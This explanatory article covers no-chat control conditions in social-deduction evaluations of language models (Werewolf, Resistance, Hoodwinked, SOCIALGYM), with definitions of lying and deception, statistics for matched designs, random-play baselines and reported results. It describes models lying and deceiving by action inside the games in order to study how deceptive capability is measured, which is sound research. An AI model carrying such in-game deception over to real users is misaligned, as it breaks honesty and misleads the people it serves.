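# Removing chat from social-deduction evaluations: what no-communication controls show about deception and persuasion

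## What is a social-deduction evaluation, and why take the chat out?

In a social-deduction game, a hidden minority plays against a majority that must identify it. In the best-known one, Werewolf (also called Mafia), a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers, who must find the werewolves before the werewolves kill too many of them. Avalon, Secret Hitler, Spyfall and the video game Among Us follow the same pattern with spies, impostors or other secret enemies. People play these games mostly by talking. They accuse one another, offer alibis, claim roles, and then vote.

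In a social-deduction evaluation, large language models play a series of social-deduction games and are scored, usually by the share of games they win on each side. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, observe that a hidden role gives a player an open incentive to deceive, so nobody has to instruct the model to lie. The rules also determine who won, so researchers don't need a second language model as judge. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, describe such judges as costly, subjective and noisy.

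It is hard to know what the score measures. A model that often wins as a werewolf may be a good liar, but it may also choose its victims well or have faced villagers who reason badly. Some researchers therefore run the game again without the chat, the free-text discussion that players read before they vote or act, and compare the two sets of results. This no-chat condition keeps the same players and the same deal of roles.

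### One round of Werewolf

*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) is a simple example with eight language-model players: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers. The Seer and the Doctor belong to the majority. A program, the Game Master, deals the roles in secret, asks each model for its moves, and keeps a separate memory for each player so that each model sees only what its role allows.

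The round opens at night. The Werewolves agree on a victim, the Doctor picks someone to protect, and the Seer picks someone to investigate and learns that player's role. These moves are simultaneous and hidden from the other players. In the morning everyone finds out who died, if anyone.

Then the players debate. Before each turn, every model bids to speak, from 0 (it will listen) to 4 (it must respond because someone has addressed it), and the highest bidder speaks. After eight turns, the debate closes and the players vote. If a majority votes for the same player, that player is exiled and the next night begins. The villagers' side wins once both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number, because the villagers can then no longer outvote them.

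Rules vary between versions, and some of the differences matter a good deal when players can't talk. In SOCIALGYM, a collection of 22 games for language models by He and colleagues, Werewolf has six players and gives the majority a Witch with potions instead of a Doctor. Roles stay hidden even after death, so the village doesn't learn whether the player it voted out was a werewolf.

Players in a social-deduction game get information through two channels. The chat carries whatever players choose to write, and the action channel carries everything they learn from each other's moves, votes, proposals and results. In Werewolf, the action channel shows players who died, the votes and who was exiled. It also shows the Seer the role of the player they investigated. Players use chat to make accusations, defend themselves and claim roles, and the Seer needs it to tell anyone else what they found.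 Without chat, a Seer who has identified a werewolf can still vote against that player, but the other villagers can at best guess why.

How much information the action channel carries depends on the game. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, sort the games by how hidden information turns into public evidence. In Werewolf-style games, it comes out through discussion, accusations, votes and deaths. In Avalon and Secret Hitler, players propose teams, hold elections and send people on missions that succeed or fail, which leaves a record anyone can study without talking. In Spyfall, the questions and answers are themselves the evidence, so little remains when chat is removed.

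### Deception, lies, persuasion and information sharing

A debate that Bailis and colleagues logged illustrates most of the distinctions we need between these terms. The Seer, Ginger, announced that Derek was a werewolf, and he was. Derek responded by inventing a role for himself and making an accusation. The researchers measured the effect of each remark by polling the players after it, in practice votes that didn't affect the game. After Ginger's announcement, some villagers believed her and others began to suspect her. Derek's defence turned an undecided villager against him. The Doctor kept suspecting Ginger until another player, Tyler, sided with her and pointed to Derek's suspicious behaviour.

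Information sharing is passing on true private knowledge. Ginger did this when she reported what her investigation had found.

Persuasion is changing another player's belief or vote by what one says, whether it is true or false. Tyler persuaded the Doctor. Before him, Ginger had persuaded part of the village with a sentence that gave the Doctor information but did not persuade the Doctor, so the same sentence can persuade some listeners and only inform others. Zhang and colleagues use a similar term, "social influence", for the ability to shape other players' beliefs and decisions through communication. Their term also leaves open whether the communication is honest.

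A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to have it believed. This is close to the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which requires a statement, the speaker's belief that it is false, an addressee, and the intention that the addressee believe it is true. Derek's invented role was a lie even though one villager didn't believe it, because a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it. A villager who accuses the wrong player in good faith is mistaken but isn't lying.

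Deception is behaviour, spoken or not, that aims to give another player a false belief. Lying is one form of it. Philosophers have long distinguished the two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways in which deception is broader. First, it does not require a statement. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Someone who wears a wedding ring without being married may also deceive others without speaking. Second, deception does not require a falsehood. In another example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. A werewolf can do the same by telling the village, accurately, that he voted to exile Derek, and omitting that Derek was already going to be exiled.

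Unlike the traditional definition, the one used here also counts failed attempts to deceive. Many philosophers treat "deceive" as a success verb, so nobody has been deceived unless somebody ends up with a false belief. Counting attempts suits the study of game records because a model that tries to mislead and fails is of some interest too. However, the researcher must then establish what the model was trying to do, and a transcript does not always make that clear.

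### Deception by a machine that says nothing

It is fair to ask whether words such as "aims" and "believes" apply to a program at all. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, work with definitions that refer only to how an agent behaves and how it would behave if things were different. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
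2. T has a false belief about φ, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Their first example is a small war game without speech. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 if T does not attack, and separately scores 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

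Suppose T attacks whenever S retreats and holds back whenever S defends. A weak S scores 1 if it retreats, because T attacks, and 2 if it defends, so it defends, as a strong S would. T now sees a defence every time but still does best to hold back, because S is strong nine times in ten. Neither side gains by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose S is weak, and let φ be "S is strong". On this account, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. T holds back, as it would against an S it knew to be strong, but it would attack an S it knew to be weak. So T believes φ, which is false. The test for intention is whether S would still defend if T were certain to hold back. A weak S would instead retreat and score 3, so it defends only for the effect on T. S has also observed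 its own type, so it does not believe that it is strong, and all three conditions hold.

Other definitions in the AI literature differ on what mental state deception requires, but none of them requires speech. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates the formal definition and specifies that any action can count, including a true statement or a strategic omission. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out and defines deception as a signal, in language or action, that leads the receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the system.

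### Four combinations, and the one line that removing chat draws

Whether a piece of play works through chat or through the action channel is therefore independent of whether it aims to create a false belief, so there are four combinations.

| | Aims at a false belief | Does not aim at a false belief | In the no-chat condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through chat | Deceiving by speech: a werewolf claims to be the Seer | Persuading with the truth: the Seer names a werewolf and wins the vote | Both disappear |
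| Through the action channel alone | Deceiving by action: a werewolf votes against his partner to pass for a villager | Neither deceiving nor persuading: a villager votes for the player she suspects | Both remain |

Removing the chat deletes the table's top row and keeps the bottom one. The columns separate honest from dishonest play, so deleting a row doesn't isolate either kind. The no-chat condition silences both the Seer and the werewolf who impersonates her, but a werewolf can still deceive the others by voting against his partner.

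The categories in the top row are also less clear-cut than their labels suggest. Deceiving by speech includes misleading truths as well as lies, so a researcher who checked every statement for accuracy would still miss some deception. The honest cell has to include sincere mistakes, because a villager who mistakenly persuades the village to exile an innocent player hasn't deceived anyone. The left-hand column also includes players outside the minority. An ordinary villager may claim to be the Seer so that the werewolves kill him and spare the real one.

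Still, the two sides use the top row differently. A werewolf who argues for exiling a villager nearly always wants the village to believe something false, even if each sentence in the argument is accurate. Villagers mostly have reason to tell the truth. Removing the chat therefore removes most of the werewolves' spoken deception along with most of the villagers' honest persuasion, and any change in the result reflects both losses.

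In Among Us, the two rows correspond to separate phases of play. Players move about and carry out tasks, then meet to talk and vote. In the version that Ahn and colleagues built, players can chat publicly only in meetings, so the researchers place verbal deception there and non-verbal deception in the task phase, where an impostor can, for example, pretend to work on a task.

### Why the win rate does not say how a model won

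A win rate counts every win equally, however it came about. Suppose a model wins seven out of ten games as the werewolves. In one, it may have talked the village into exiling the Seer. In another, it may have killed the Seer on the first night by luck. In a third, the villagers may have known whom to suspect but split their votes.

Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem in training. They argue that a final result mixes the inference of hidden roles, public communication, vote coordination and the other players' responses into a single sparse signal. The opponents are a particular concern, since a minority can beat a majority that would have lost to almost anyone. More generally, He and colleagues note that a model's score depends on whom it plays, so they balance the opponents in their tournament. Balancing makes the comparison between models fairer, but it does not show which skill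 produced the wins.

Team results also obscure how well each player deceived the others. A werewolf exiled on the first day still wins if his partner survives to the end, even though he failed to pass as a villager.

Several groups have responded by examining more than who wins. Bailis and colleagues concede that win rates do not explain the skills behind the victories, and they study more closely how models play the Seer. *WOLF* (2025) criticises earlier evaluations for recording wins and eliminations without labelling which statements were lies or which lies the other players caught. *QUACK* (2026) adds that two settings with comparable win rates can differ sharply in how well the players' reasoning is grounded in what they have observed. Votes give more detailed evidence than wins, but *Beyond Survival* (2025) points out that a player may vote deceptively, so a vote for the wrong person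 need not mean a wrong belief.

The same caution applies to ratings. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) introduces a "Deception ELO" as a measure of deceptive capability. Elo, the rating system used in competitive chess, turns wins and losses against rated opponents into a number. Whatever the rating is called, a player may win for reasons other than deception, and ruling those out requires evidence about how the player won.

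### Two reasons for taking the chat out

The no-chat condition is one attempt to get such evidence, and researchers have given two different reasons for running it.

The earlier example comes from *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), a text game in which one killer and several innocent players search a locked house for the key. After each murder, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to banish. O'Gara compares games with and without discussion to isolate the effect of deception and lie detection on the outcome. The reasoning is that the killer lies during the discussion, so removing it should show what happens without the lying.

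Removing discussion from the game removes more than deception, as a sample exchange shows. Sally says that she saw Lena kill Bryce in the hallway. Lena, who did kill him, replies that she was in the bathroom the whole time and that Sally is trying to frame her. Tim saw nothing and finds Sally's accusation convincing. Without discussion, Tim would hear neither Lena's lie nor Sally's true report, which was his only evidence. O'Gara recognises that discussion can spread both lies and true information, so he separates players who witnessed the murder from those who did not. He also defines deception as AI behaviour that systematically causes others to adopt false beliefs, which includes conduct other than speech that is still possible in a game without discussion.

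He and colleagues ask for less. They replay games without discussion to learn how much of what their evaluation measures depends on what the players say. That is a question about the top row of the table as a whole, and the control suits it. The quantity it yields is the chat effect, the value of some measure with chat minus its value without:

chat effect = value with chat − value without chat

The measure can be a win rate, a rate of correct votes or anything else that exists in both conditions. Reading the chat effect as the effect of deception, as O'Gara's stated aim suggests, requires a further inference, because lies and true reports can move the same measure in opposite directions. If the killer's lies reduced the innocent players' wins by ten in every hundred games and the innocent players' true reports added ten, the chat effect on their win rate would be zero, even though talk decided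 many of the games.

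## How is a matched condition without chat built?

The difference between win rates with and without chat isolates the effect of chat only if the games are otherwise alike. He and colleagues come close to this with four of their 22 games, and their procedure is a good model.

### Building the two conditions

The researcher first fixes which model sits in which seat, which role each seat gets, and anything else the rules settle before the first move. The models play this setup with chat, then play it again without chat. In SOCIALGYM, a round of Werewolf has five phases, three at night and two during the day. Without the discussion phase, the game goes straight from the last night phase to the vote.

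The rules text has to change as well. On every turn, a SOCIALGYM player receives a prompt with the rules, its goal, its private information, the visible history and the available actions. He et al. deleted the discussion from both the rules text and play. If the rules still mention discussion, a Seer may plan around a debate that never happens. Such mentions are easy to overlook. In Hoodwinked, O'Gara tells players at the start of the prompt that after a killing "you will have the chance to speak with the other players", so a silent version needs a different opening.

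The matched condition removes chat and keeps everything else the same, including the win conditions. Werewolf players still kill, investigate, use potions and vote. In Resistance, a five-player game in which hidden Spies try to sabotage missions, leaders still propose teams, players approve or reject them, and everyone sees each mission's result.

Removing communication can greatly change the results. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) compared five agent designs in seven-player Werewolf. As villagers, they won 16% to 30% of their games with communication and 4% to 6% without it.

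Instead of deleting the discussion phase, a designer could keep it and have everyone say nothing. Some of the change in results could then come from how the players interpret the silence, since language models sometimes treat silence as a move. One agent in the same project, playing a Werewolf, considered staying quiet so that the others would suspect each other. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, writing strategy advice for itself in SOCIALGYM, warned that being quiet invites suspicion. The distortion may be small when everyone is silent, because nobody stands out, but deleting the phase avoids it.

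### Why replaying deals reduces the noise but does not remove it

Some deals are easier than others. Strong villagers may face weak werewolves in one and equally strong werewolves in the next. Using the same deals in both conditions prevents one condition from getting more of the easy ones by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach for ordinary tests, where it means comparing two models question by question instead of by their averages.

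This addresses only part of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the particular questions in a test, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. The two variances add up to the total. Here, a deal corresponds to a question. Pairing can reduce the data noise but not the prediction noise, which Wang found is typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons.

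Prediction noise can enter a game at many points. Language models normally sample their output, assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and drawing one at random. He et al. left their ten models at the default sampling settings. Their tournament took about 156,000 model calls over 4,588 games, or 34 calls per game, and any of these calls could change the course of a game. Two plays of the same deal can diverge on the first night, before anyone would have spoken, because the werewolves choose a different victim.

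In Survivor, an extreme case, six players vote each other out until three remain, and a jury then picks the winner. He et al. played the same deals twice with discussion, and the winner changed in 73% of them. Picking both winners at random from the six players would give different winners in 83% of deals, so the deal had little influence on who won. They therefore compared votes instead of wins for this game.

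Comparing a condition with itself in this way seems worth doing in any such study. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, on two samples from the same model. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two scores for the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If two runs with chat differ by eight points on the same deals, an eight-point difference between the chat and no-chat conditions is very little evidence that chat has an effect.

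Switching the randomness off instead has drawbacks. Researchers can fix the random seed, so that the same model gives the same reply to the same prompt. Wang calls this brittle, and it is poorly suited to this comparison because removing the chat changes the prompt, after which the two games can diverge anyway. Researchers can also lower the temperature, the setting that controls how far sampling strays from the most likely text. Miller advises against this. It changes the behaviour under study, and it can also increase the noise between deals. Suppose the villagers have a 60% chance of winning one deal and a 40% chance of winning another. If a temperature of zero turned these into a certain win and a certain loss, the measured win rate would depend far more on which deals the researcher drew.

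### What else disappears with the chat

Even perfectly matched conditions differ in more than persuasive text, because messages in these games serve several functions at once and the no-chat condition removes all of them.

The most obvious loss is shared facts, such as the Seer's findings or a witness's report. In SOCIALGYM's six-player Werewolf, a Seer who investigates someone at random on the first night has a two-in-five chance of finding one of the two werewolves, but without chat that discovery affects only the Seer's own vote. This loss would lower the majority's win rate even if no werewolf ever lied.

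Players also use chat to coordinate their votes. Villagers who don't know who the werewolves are can still gain by voting together, because scattered votes may exile nobody. Dead Last isolates this use of chat fairly well because it has no hidden roles. Its three finalists share 100 points only if they all propose the same split. He et al. found that 40% of finals ended in an agreed split with discussion and 2% without it. Removing chat from Werewolf favours the werewolf minority, who lose less coordination than the villagers because each werewolf still sees at night whom its partner votes to kill.

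A model may do some of its reasoning in the messages it writes. SOCIALGYM's prompt requires a reply containing only an action and its argument, and He and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models, a family of open-weight models, with their thinking mode off. The message may then be the only place where the model works through the evidence in words before it votes. Without chat, it could vote worse simply because it has reasoned less, although replacing each message with a private reasoning turn recovered little of the villagers' losses. The agents in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* write out private reasoning before each statement and each vote, so removing chat takes away less of their reasoning.

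Removing the chat also shortens the prompt, which could help a model. O'Gara's prompts occasionally exceeded GPT-3's context window (the amount of text it could take in), and he then replaced the earliest turns with an ellipsis. A player could lose its record of what it saw early in the game just because the others had talked a lot. The open-weight models in He and colleagues' games had a window of 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words), so this is less of a worry there. Still, a long discussion puts more text between evidence and the vote that depends on it.

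Chat also repeats players' names in the prompt, and a model may pick a name because it keeps appearing there. In Insider, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, then try to identify the one player who knew it all along. Ordinary Citizens played by the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, tended to copy one player's accusation word for word. In Survivor and Dead Last, after a player called for a vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to that person, compared with 24% by chance. Some of this is presumably persuasion by argument, but if repetition also affects votes, it would benefit whichever side accused first.

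### Which games can players still play in silence?

Ten of the SOCIALGYM games involve discussion among more than two players, and He and colleagues could remove chat from four of them: Werewolf, Resistance, Survivor and Dead Last. In the other six, speech is itself a move. Survivor and Dead Last have no hidden roles, so the control covers only two of the collection's six hidden-role games. The table shows why some games can be played without chat.

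| Game | What players say | What remains as evidence in silence | Playable without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | Discussion before each vote | Deaths, votes and the Seer's investigations | Yes |
| Resistance | Discussion around missions | Team proposals, approval votes and mission results | Yes |
| Hoodwinked | One statement each after a murder | Who was in the room, and any murder witnessed | Yes |
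| Chameleon | One clue each, then discussion | Nothing | No |
| Spyfall | Questions and answers about a secret location | At most, earlier votes | No |
| Carrot-Parsnip | Three rounds of discussion | Nothing | Only as a guessing game |

In Chameleon, four Citizens know a secret word and the fifth player, the Chameleon, does not. Each player gives a clue, and a Citizen's clue should show knowledge of the word without revealing it. The players then discuss and vote, and if the Chameleon is caught, it gets to guess the word.

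A researcher could keep the clues and cut only the discussion that follows, but players would still be communicating in words through their clues. Cutting the discussion might also improve the Citizens' results just by stopping them from giving away the secret word. Citizens played by GPT-5-mini named the word during the discussion in 70% of games, and those played by GPT-4o did so in 96%, often while explaining why a clue looked suspicious. A caught Chameleon then guessed the word in 63% of games, compared with 15% when nobody had named it.

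In Carrot-Parsnip, a very simple social-deduction game, one of five players is secretly the Parsnip and the other four are Carrots. After three rounds of talk, the players vote once, and anyone who receives at least three votes is eliminated. The Carrots win only if they eliminate the Parsnip. Players do nothing but talk before the vote, so without chat the Carrots can only guess who the Parsnip is.

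We can calculate the win rate from that guessing without running any games. If each Carrot votes at random for one of the other four players, and the Parsnip never votes for itself, the chance that at least three Carrots choose the Parsnip is 13 in 256, or about 5%. If the Carrots instead agreed on one of the five players at random, they would win 20% of the time. Talk could therefore quadruple their win rate just by helping them coordinate, even if it revealed nothing about anyone's role. When GPT-4o-mini filled all five seats, the Carrots won 25% of 250 games. That is only slightly above the 20% from coordinated guessing, so comparing it with 5% could overstate how well they detected the Parsnip.

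For a game like this, keeping the chat and removing the secret role is more informative. In one such test, four copies of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast played with one copy of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3, and the Carrots did not know whether the game had a Parsnip. The group eliminated Haiku in 23 of the 50 games where it was the Parsnip and in 5 of the 50 where all five players were Carrots, so the Groks were evidently reacting to more than the presence of a different model.

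### How many games does the comparison need?

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. With deals in place of questions and conditions in place of models, it reads

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of deals, A is the condition with chat, B is the condition without, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ (80% power). The bracketed terms are the noise, where ω² is the variance across deals of the difference in win probability between A and B, σ² is the average variance between repeated plays of one deal, and K is the number of times the models play each deal in each condition.

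It is easiest to start without pairing, so that every game uses a fresh deal. The bracket is then the variance of one result with chat plus the variance of one result without. If we count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, a side that wins about half its games has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To detect a change of 10 percentage points, we need

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.10² = 392

games, or about 390 in each condition.

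Often the more interesting question is whether chat matters more to one model than to another. This compares two chat effects and so involves four win rates, since each model plays with and without chat. If the effects differ by 10 points, the calculation becomes

n = 7.84 × (4 × 0.25) / 0.10² = 784

games in each of the four cells. That is more than 3,100 games in total, four times as many as for the single chat effect.

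Pairing lowers these numbers to the extent that a deal which is hard with chat is also hard without it. For win rates near 50%, the requirement for a single chat effect becomes approximately

n = 392 × (1 − ρ)

deals, where ρ is the correlation between a deal's result with chat and its result without.

Sampling limits how large ρ can be. Suppose, as in one of Miller's illustrations, that the chance of success varies evenly across deals from 0 to 1. Differences between deals then account for one third of the total variance of 0.25, and sampling accounts for the rest. Even if every deal were equally hard in both conditions, ρ would be only 1/3, and n would fall to about 260. If a deal's difficulty in one condition had a correlation of 0.5 with its difficulty in the other, ρ would be 1/6 and n about 330. The same proportional savings would reduce the 784 games per cell to about 520 and 650.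 These reductions are useful, but not large enough to make a small study adequate.

Playing each deal several times reduces the sampling noise further but requires more games in total. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, five plays per condition would lower the requirement to 118 deals but raise the number of games per condition from about 330 to 590. Wang recommends averaging over repeated answers, which makes sense for a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, but a computer can deal new games of Werewolf indefinitely. A researcher who can run only a limited number of games should therefore probably use most of them for new deals and keep some repeats for the null test.

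He and colleagues played 270 Werewolf deals in each condition, which is enough to detect a change of about 12 percentage points in the overall win rate, even if pairing adds no precision. But ten models share those games, so each model plays only 27 per condition on each side. For a single model on one side, a win rate near 50% would have to change by about 38 points to be detected, and two models' chat effects would have to differ by about 54 points.

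Counting votes instead of wins gives more data, but less than the number of votes suggests. Players in the same game read the same messages and react to the same deaths, so their votes are not independent. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping in a reading-comprehension test made the standard error about three times too small. Treating the whole game as the unit of analysis corrects for this, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions rather than their individual paraphrases.

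A study that finds no significant effect of chat may be too small to detect one. To conclude that chat makes no practical difference, researchers need an equivalence test and must decide in advance how small an effect has to be to count as negligible.

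## What does a change in win rate show?

A win rate means little until we know how often the same side would win by chance. Suppose one Mafia member plays against four villagers in a game of Mafia that starts with a day vote. Each vote removes a player at random, and each night the Mafia member kills a villager.

The first vote removes the Mafia member one time in five. Otherwise it removes a villager, a second villager dies in the night, and the three remaining players vote again, now with a one-in-three chance of hitting the Mafia member. If they miss, the Mafia member faces a single villager and wins. The majority's chance of winning is therefore

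1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15

or 47%. The Mafia member wins the other 53% of games without deceiving or persuading anyone.

*A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) derives a general formula for the probability that a lone Mafia member among n players wins. It is (n − 1)!! / n!!, where k!! is the product of every second positive integer from k down. For five players, that is (4 × 2) / (5 × 3 × 1) = 8/15, as above.

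Under the formula, adding villagers can raise the Mafia's chance of winning. The Mafia member wins 37.5% of games with four players and 40.6% with nine. This is because an even-numbered game can come down to a final vote between two players, which Migdał settles with a coin toss, while the last vote in an odd-numbered game is among three. Under the more common rule that the Mafia wins once the villagers no longer outnumber it, there is no coin toss, and the four-player figure doubles to 75%. A baseline therefore applies only to the exact rules used to calculate it.

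We can calculate a rough baseline in the same way for SOCIALGYM's Werewolf, which has six players, two of them werewolves, and starts at night. If we ignore the special roles and assume every vote exiles someone at random, the first night leaves five players. The village must then exile a werewolf in the first vote (a 2/5 chance) and the other in the second (1/3), because a miss on either day gives the werewolves parity and the win. The village therefore wins about 13% of games and the werewolves 87%. The Seer and the Witch could make the true figure quite different, but werewolves who win a little over half their games in this setup are probably doing worse than they would if everyone voted at random.

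When a game is too complicated for a formula, researchers can run it with random players, as He and colleagues did for their hidden-role games. With random play, Resistance was balanced, but in Chameleon the Chameleon had a 200-point Elo advantage, which corresponds to winning about 76% of games.

### What honest talk can do to a win rate

Random elimination is a higher standard than it sounds, because villagers with no private information can't beat it against a Mafia that makes no mistakes. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved this in *Mafia*. While the villagers are the majority, they can force a random elimination however the Mafia votes. Everyone announces a number at the same moment, the sum determines a player, and all the villagers vote for that player. The villagers can't do better because the Mafia can copy any cleverer procedure and pass for villagers. *A Theoretical Study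 of Mafia Games* (2008) adds that random play is optimal for both sides only while the villagers are in the majority.

In this version of the game, then, ideal villagers have nothing to tell each other and need chat only to vote together. Migdał suggests that we could learn about manipulation and deception from departures from the random baseline. That is reasonable here, because a Mafia that loses more often than the baseline must be revealing itself somehow.

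It stops being reasonable once someone on the majority side has private knowledge. Suppose one of the four villagers in the five-player game is a Detective, the theorists' name for the Seer, who investigates one player after each night's killing. Suppose first that nobody can talk, so the Detective can use what she learns only in her own vote. We can let everyone else vote at random and break ties at random.

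Her knowledge matters only if she survives both the first vote and the first night while the Mafia member is still in the game, which happens in 2/5 of games. Three players are then left, and investigating either of the other two tells her which one is the Mafia member. She votes accordingly. The remaining villager picks the Mafia member half the time, which settles the matter. Otherwise he votes for the Detective, and the Mafia member is removed only if its own vote produces a three-way tie that goes against it. The chance of removing the Mafia member is

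1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 7/12

instead of 1/3. Over all games, this raises the majority's win rate by 2/5 × (7/12 − 1/3) = 1/10. So a silent Detective lowers the Mafia member's win rate from 53% to 43%.

Now suppose that the players can talk, and talk perfectly. Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, worked out the best strategies for one Mafia member and one Detective. The Detective's problem is that naming herself would make her the next victim, so Brand's solution uses cryptography:

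1. On the first day, every player posts an anonymous message that claims to come from either a Villager or the Detective.
2. The Detective's message also contains a secret, randomly ordered list of the other players. The players can read a name on it only by pooling their pieces of the code.
3. Each day, the group uncovers the next surviving name on the list and votes that player out, so it never removes the Detective by accident.
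4. The Detective investigates players from the other end of the list. If she finds the Mafia member, she announces it with a digital signature that nobody else could forge.

If the Mafia member pretends to be the Detective, there are two Detective messages, which proves everyone else innocent. With five or more players, the villagers can then vote out both claimants in turn and be certain to win. Brand proves that the Mafia member can do no better than imitate a Villager by day and kill at random by night.

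With five players, the Mafia member now wins only if it survives the first vote (3/4), kills the Detective that night (1/3) and survives a three-way vote the next day (2/3). The probability of all three is 1/6, or 17%. The chat effect on its win rate is 17% minus 43%, a fall of about 27 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the effect of chat, because it compares silent villagers who guess with talking villagers who play perfectly.

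The Mafia member in Brand's game also lies well. It falsely claims to be a Villager, and nothing in its message gives it away. Its win rate still falls 27 points when chat is allowed, because chat also lets the Detective coordinate the votes and report what she finds. The fall is therefore not evidence of poor deception.

Braverman and colleagues found that one Detective makes an even bigger difference in large games. Without a Detective, the contest is even when the Mafia's size is about the square root of the population, on the order of 100 members among 10,000 people. With a single Detective whose findings can reach the others, the Mafia must be a fixed share of the population for an even contest. In their strategy, the most valuable information the Detective passes on is a list of players she knows are innocent. Those players can then vote as a bloc, much as the Mafia does, even after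 the Detective dies.

### The SOCIALGYM experiment

A study by He and colleagues compared four games in which language models did the talking. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Google's Gemma3, and four of Alibaba's Qwen models. In Werewolf only, the researchers added a third condition that replaced each speaking turn with a private reasoning turn.

| Game | Games per condition | Measure | With chat | Private reasoning | No chat |
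|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 270 | Games won by the werewolves | 56% | 69% | 73% |
| Resistance | 270 | Games won by the Spies | 59% | – | 70% |
| Survivor | 90 | Ballots naming the player voted out | 78% | – | 62% |
| Dead Last | 150 | Finals ending in an agreed split | 40% | – | 2% |

Chat lowered the minority's win rate in both hidden-role games, by 17 percentage points in Werewolf and 11 in Resistance. If we treat the games as independent and ignore the pairing of deals, the 95% intervals for these drops are roughly 9 to 25 points in Werewolf and 3 to 19 in Resistance. We can be fairly confident that chat hurt the minority in both games, but not about how much. Older results are consistent with this. In Hoodwinked, for instance, O'Gara found that GPT-3.5 players banished the killer in 43% of games with discussion and 32% without.

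Win rates in Resistance may have changed less because players can still see team proposals, votes and mission results without chat. Random play gives neither side an edge, so the Spies did better than chance both with and without chat.

The other two games, Survivor and Dead Last, are useful because they have no hidden sides. In Survivor, random voting would put 55% of ballots on the player voted out, since that player is whoever gets the most ballots. The models were 23 points above this with discussion and 7 points above it in silence, so most of their ability to vote together came from talking. When a model in either game called for a vote against someone, it usually wasn't misleading the other players about its intentions. Its own next vote went to that player 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

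A win rate can fall sharply for reasons that have nothing to do with deception. When discussion was removed from Dead Last, the finalists hardly ever agreed on how to split the points, and every model's win rate fell to 2% or below, the largest change in the experiment.

### How the village loses in silence

The votes in Werewolf show that the village's losses without chat come from members other than the Seer. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time without chat. The other members did so 53% of the time with chat and 40% without it, which is about the same as the 41% expected from random voting.

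We should expect this from the rules, because on the first day an ordinary villager has seen only who died, which is almost no evidence of who did it.

One well-informed vote often isn't enough to eliminate a werewolf. Suppose two werewolves, the Seer and two other villagers remain after the first night, and the Seer has identified one of the werewolves. If both werewolves vote for the same villager, the village can outvote them only if all three of its members vote for the same werewolf. If the other two villagers each pick at random from the four other players, both will vote with the Seer one time in sixteen. With chat, the Seer can win the vote by convincing both of them.

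The best village team, GPT-5-mini's, won 26 of its 27 games with chat (96%) and 8 of 27 without it (30%). Luck is unlikely to explain a difference that large, even with so few games.

### What the private reasoning turn rules out

The village might also have lost more often because players with no messages to write reasoned less. The private reasoning turn tests this explanation. If the lost reasoning were the main cause, the werewolves' win rate should have fallen back to near 56%. It was 69%, compared with 73% in plain silence. By the same rough calculation as before, the 4-point difference has a 95% interval of about −4 to 12 points, so it could easily be zero. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 6 of 27 games (22%) with private reasoning, two fewer than in plain silence, and that difference is no more than noise.

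Lost reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain most of the village's losses. GPT-5-mini was the model least likely to be affected, because it is a reasoning model, and He and colleagues left its built-in reasoning at the default level. The result is more informative for the other nine models, although a private turn could still have helped some of them by a few points.

He and colleagues conclude that the gain from discussion comes from what the other players say. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show which statements matter, because the private turn removes all of them together, including a true report from the Seer, a proposal that everyone vote for the same player and a werewolf's false alibi.

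### The chat effect is a net sum

It helps to write out what the chat effect on the minority's win rate contains:

chat effect = gain from the minority's misleading speech − loss from the majority's information sharing − loss from the majority's coordination

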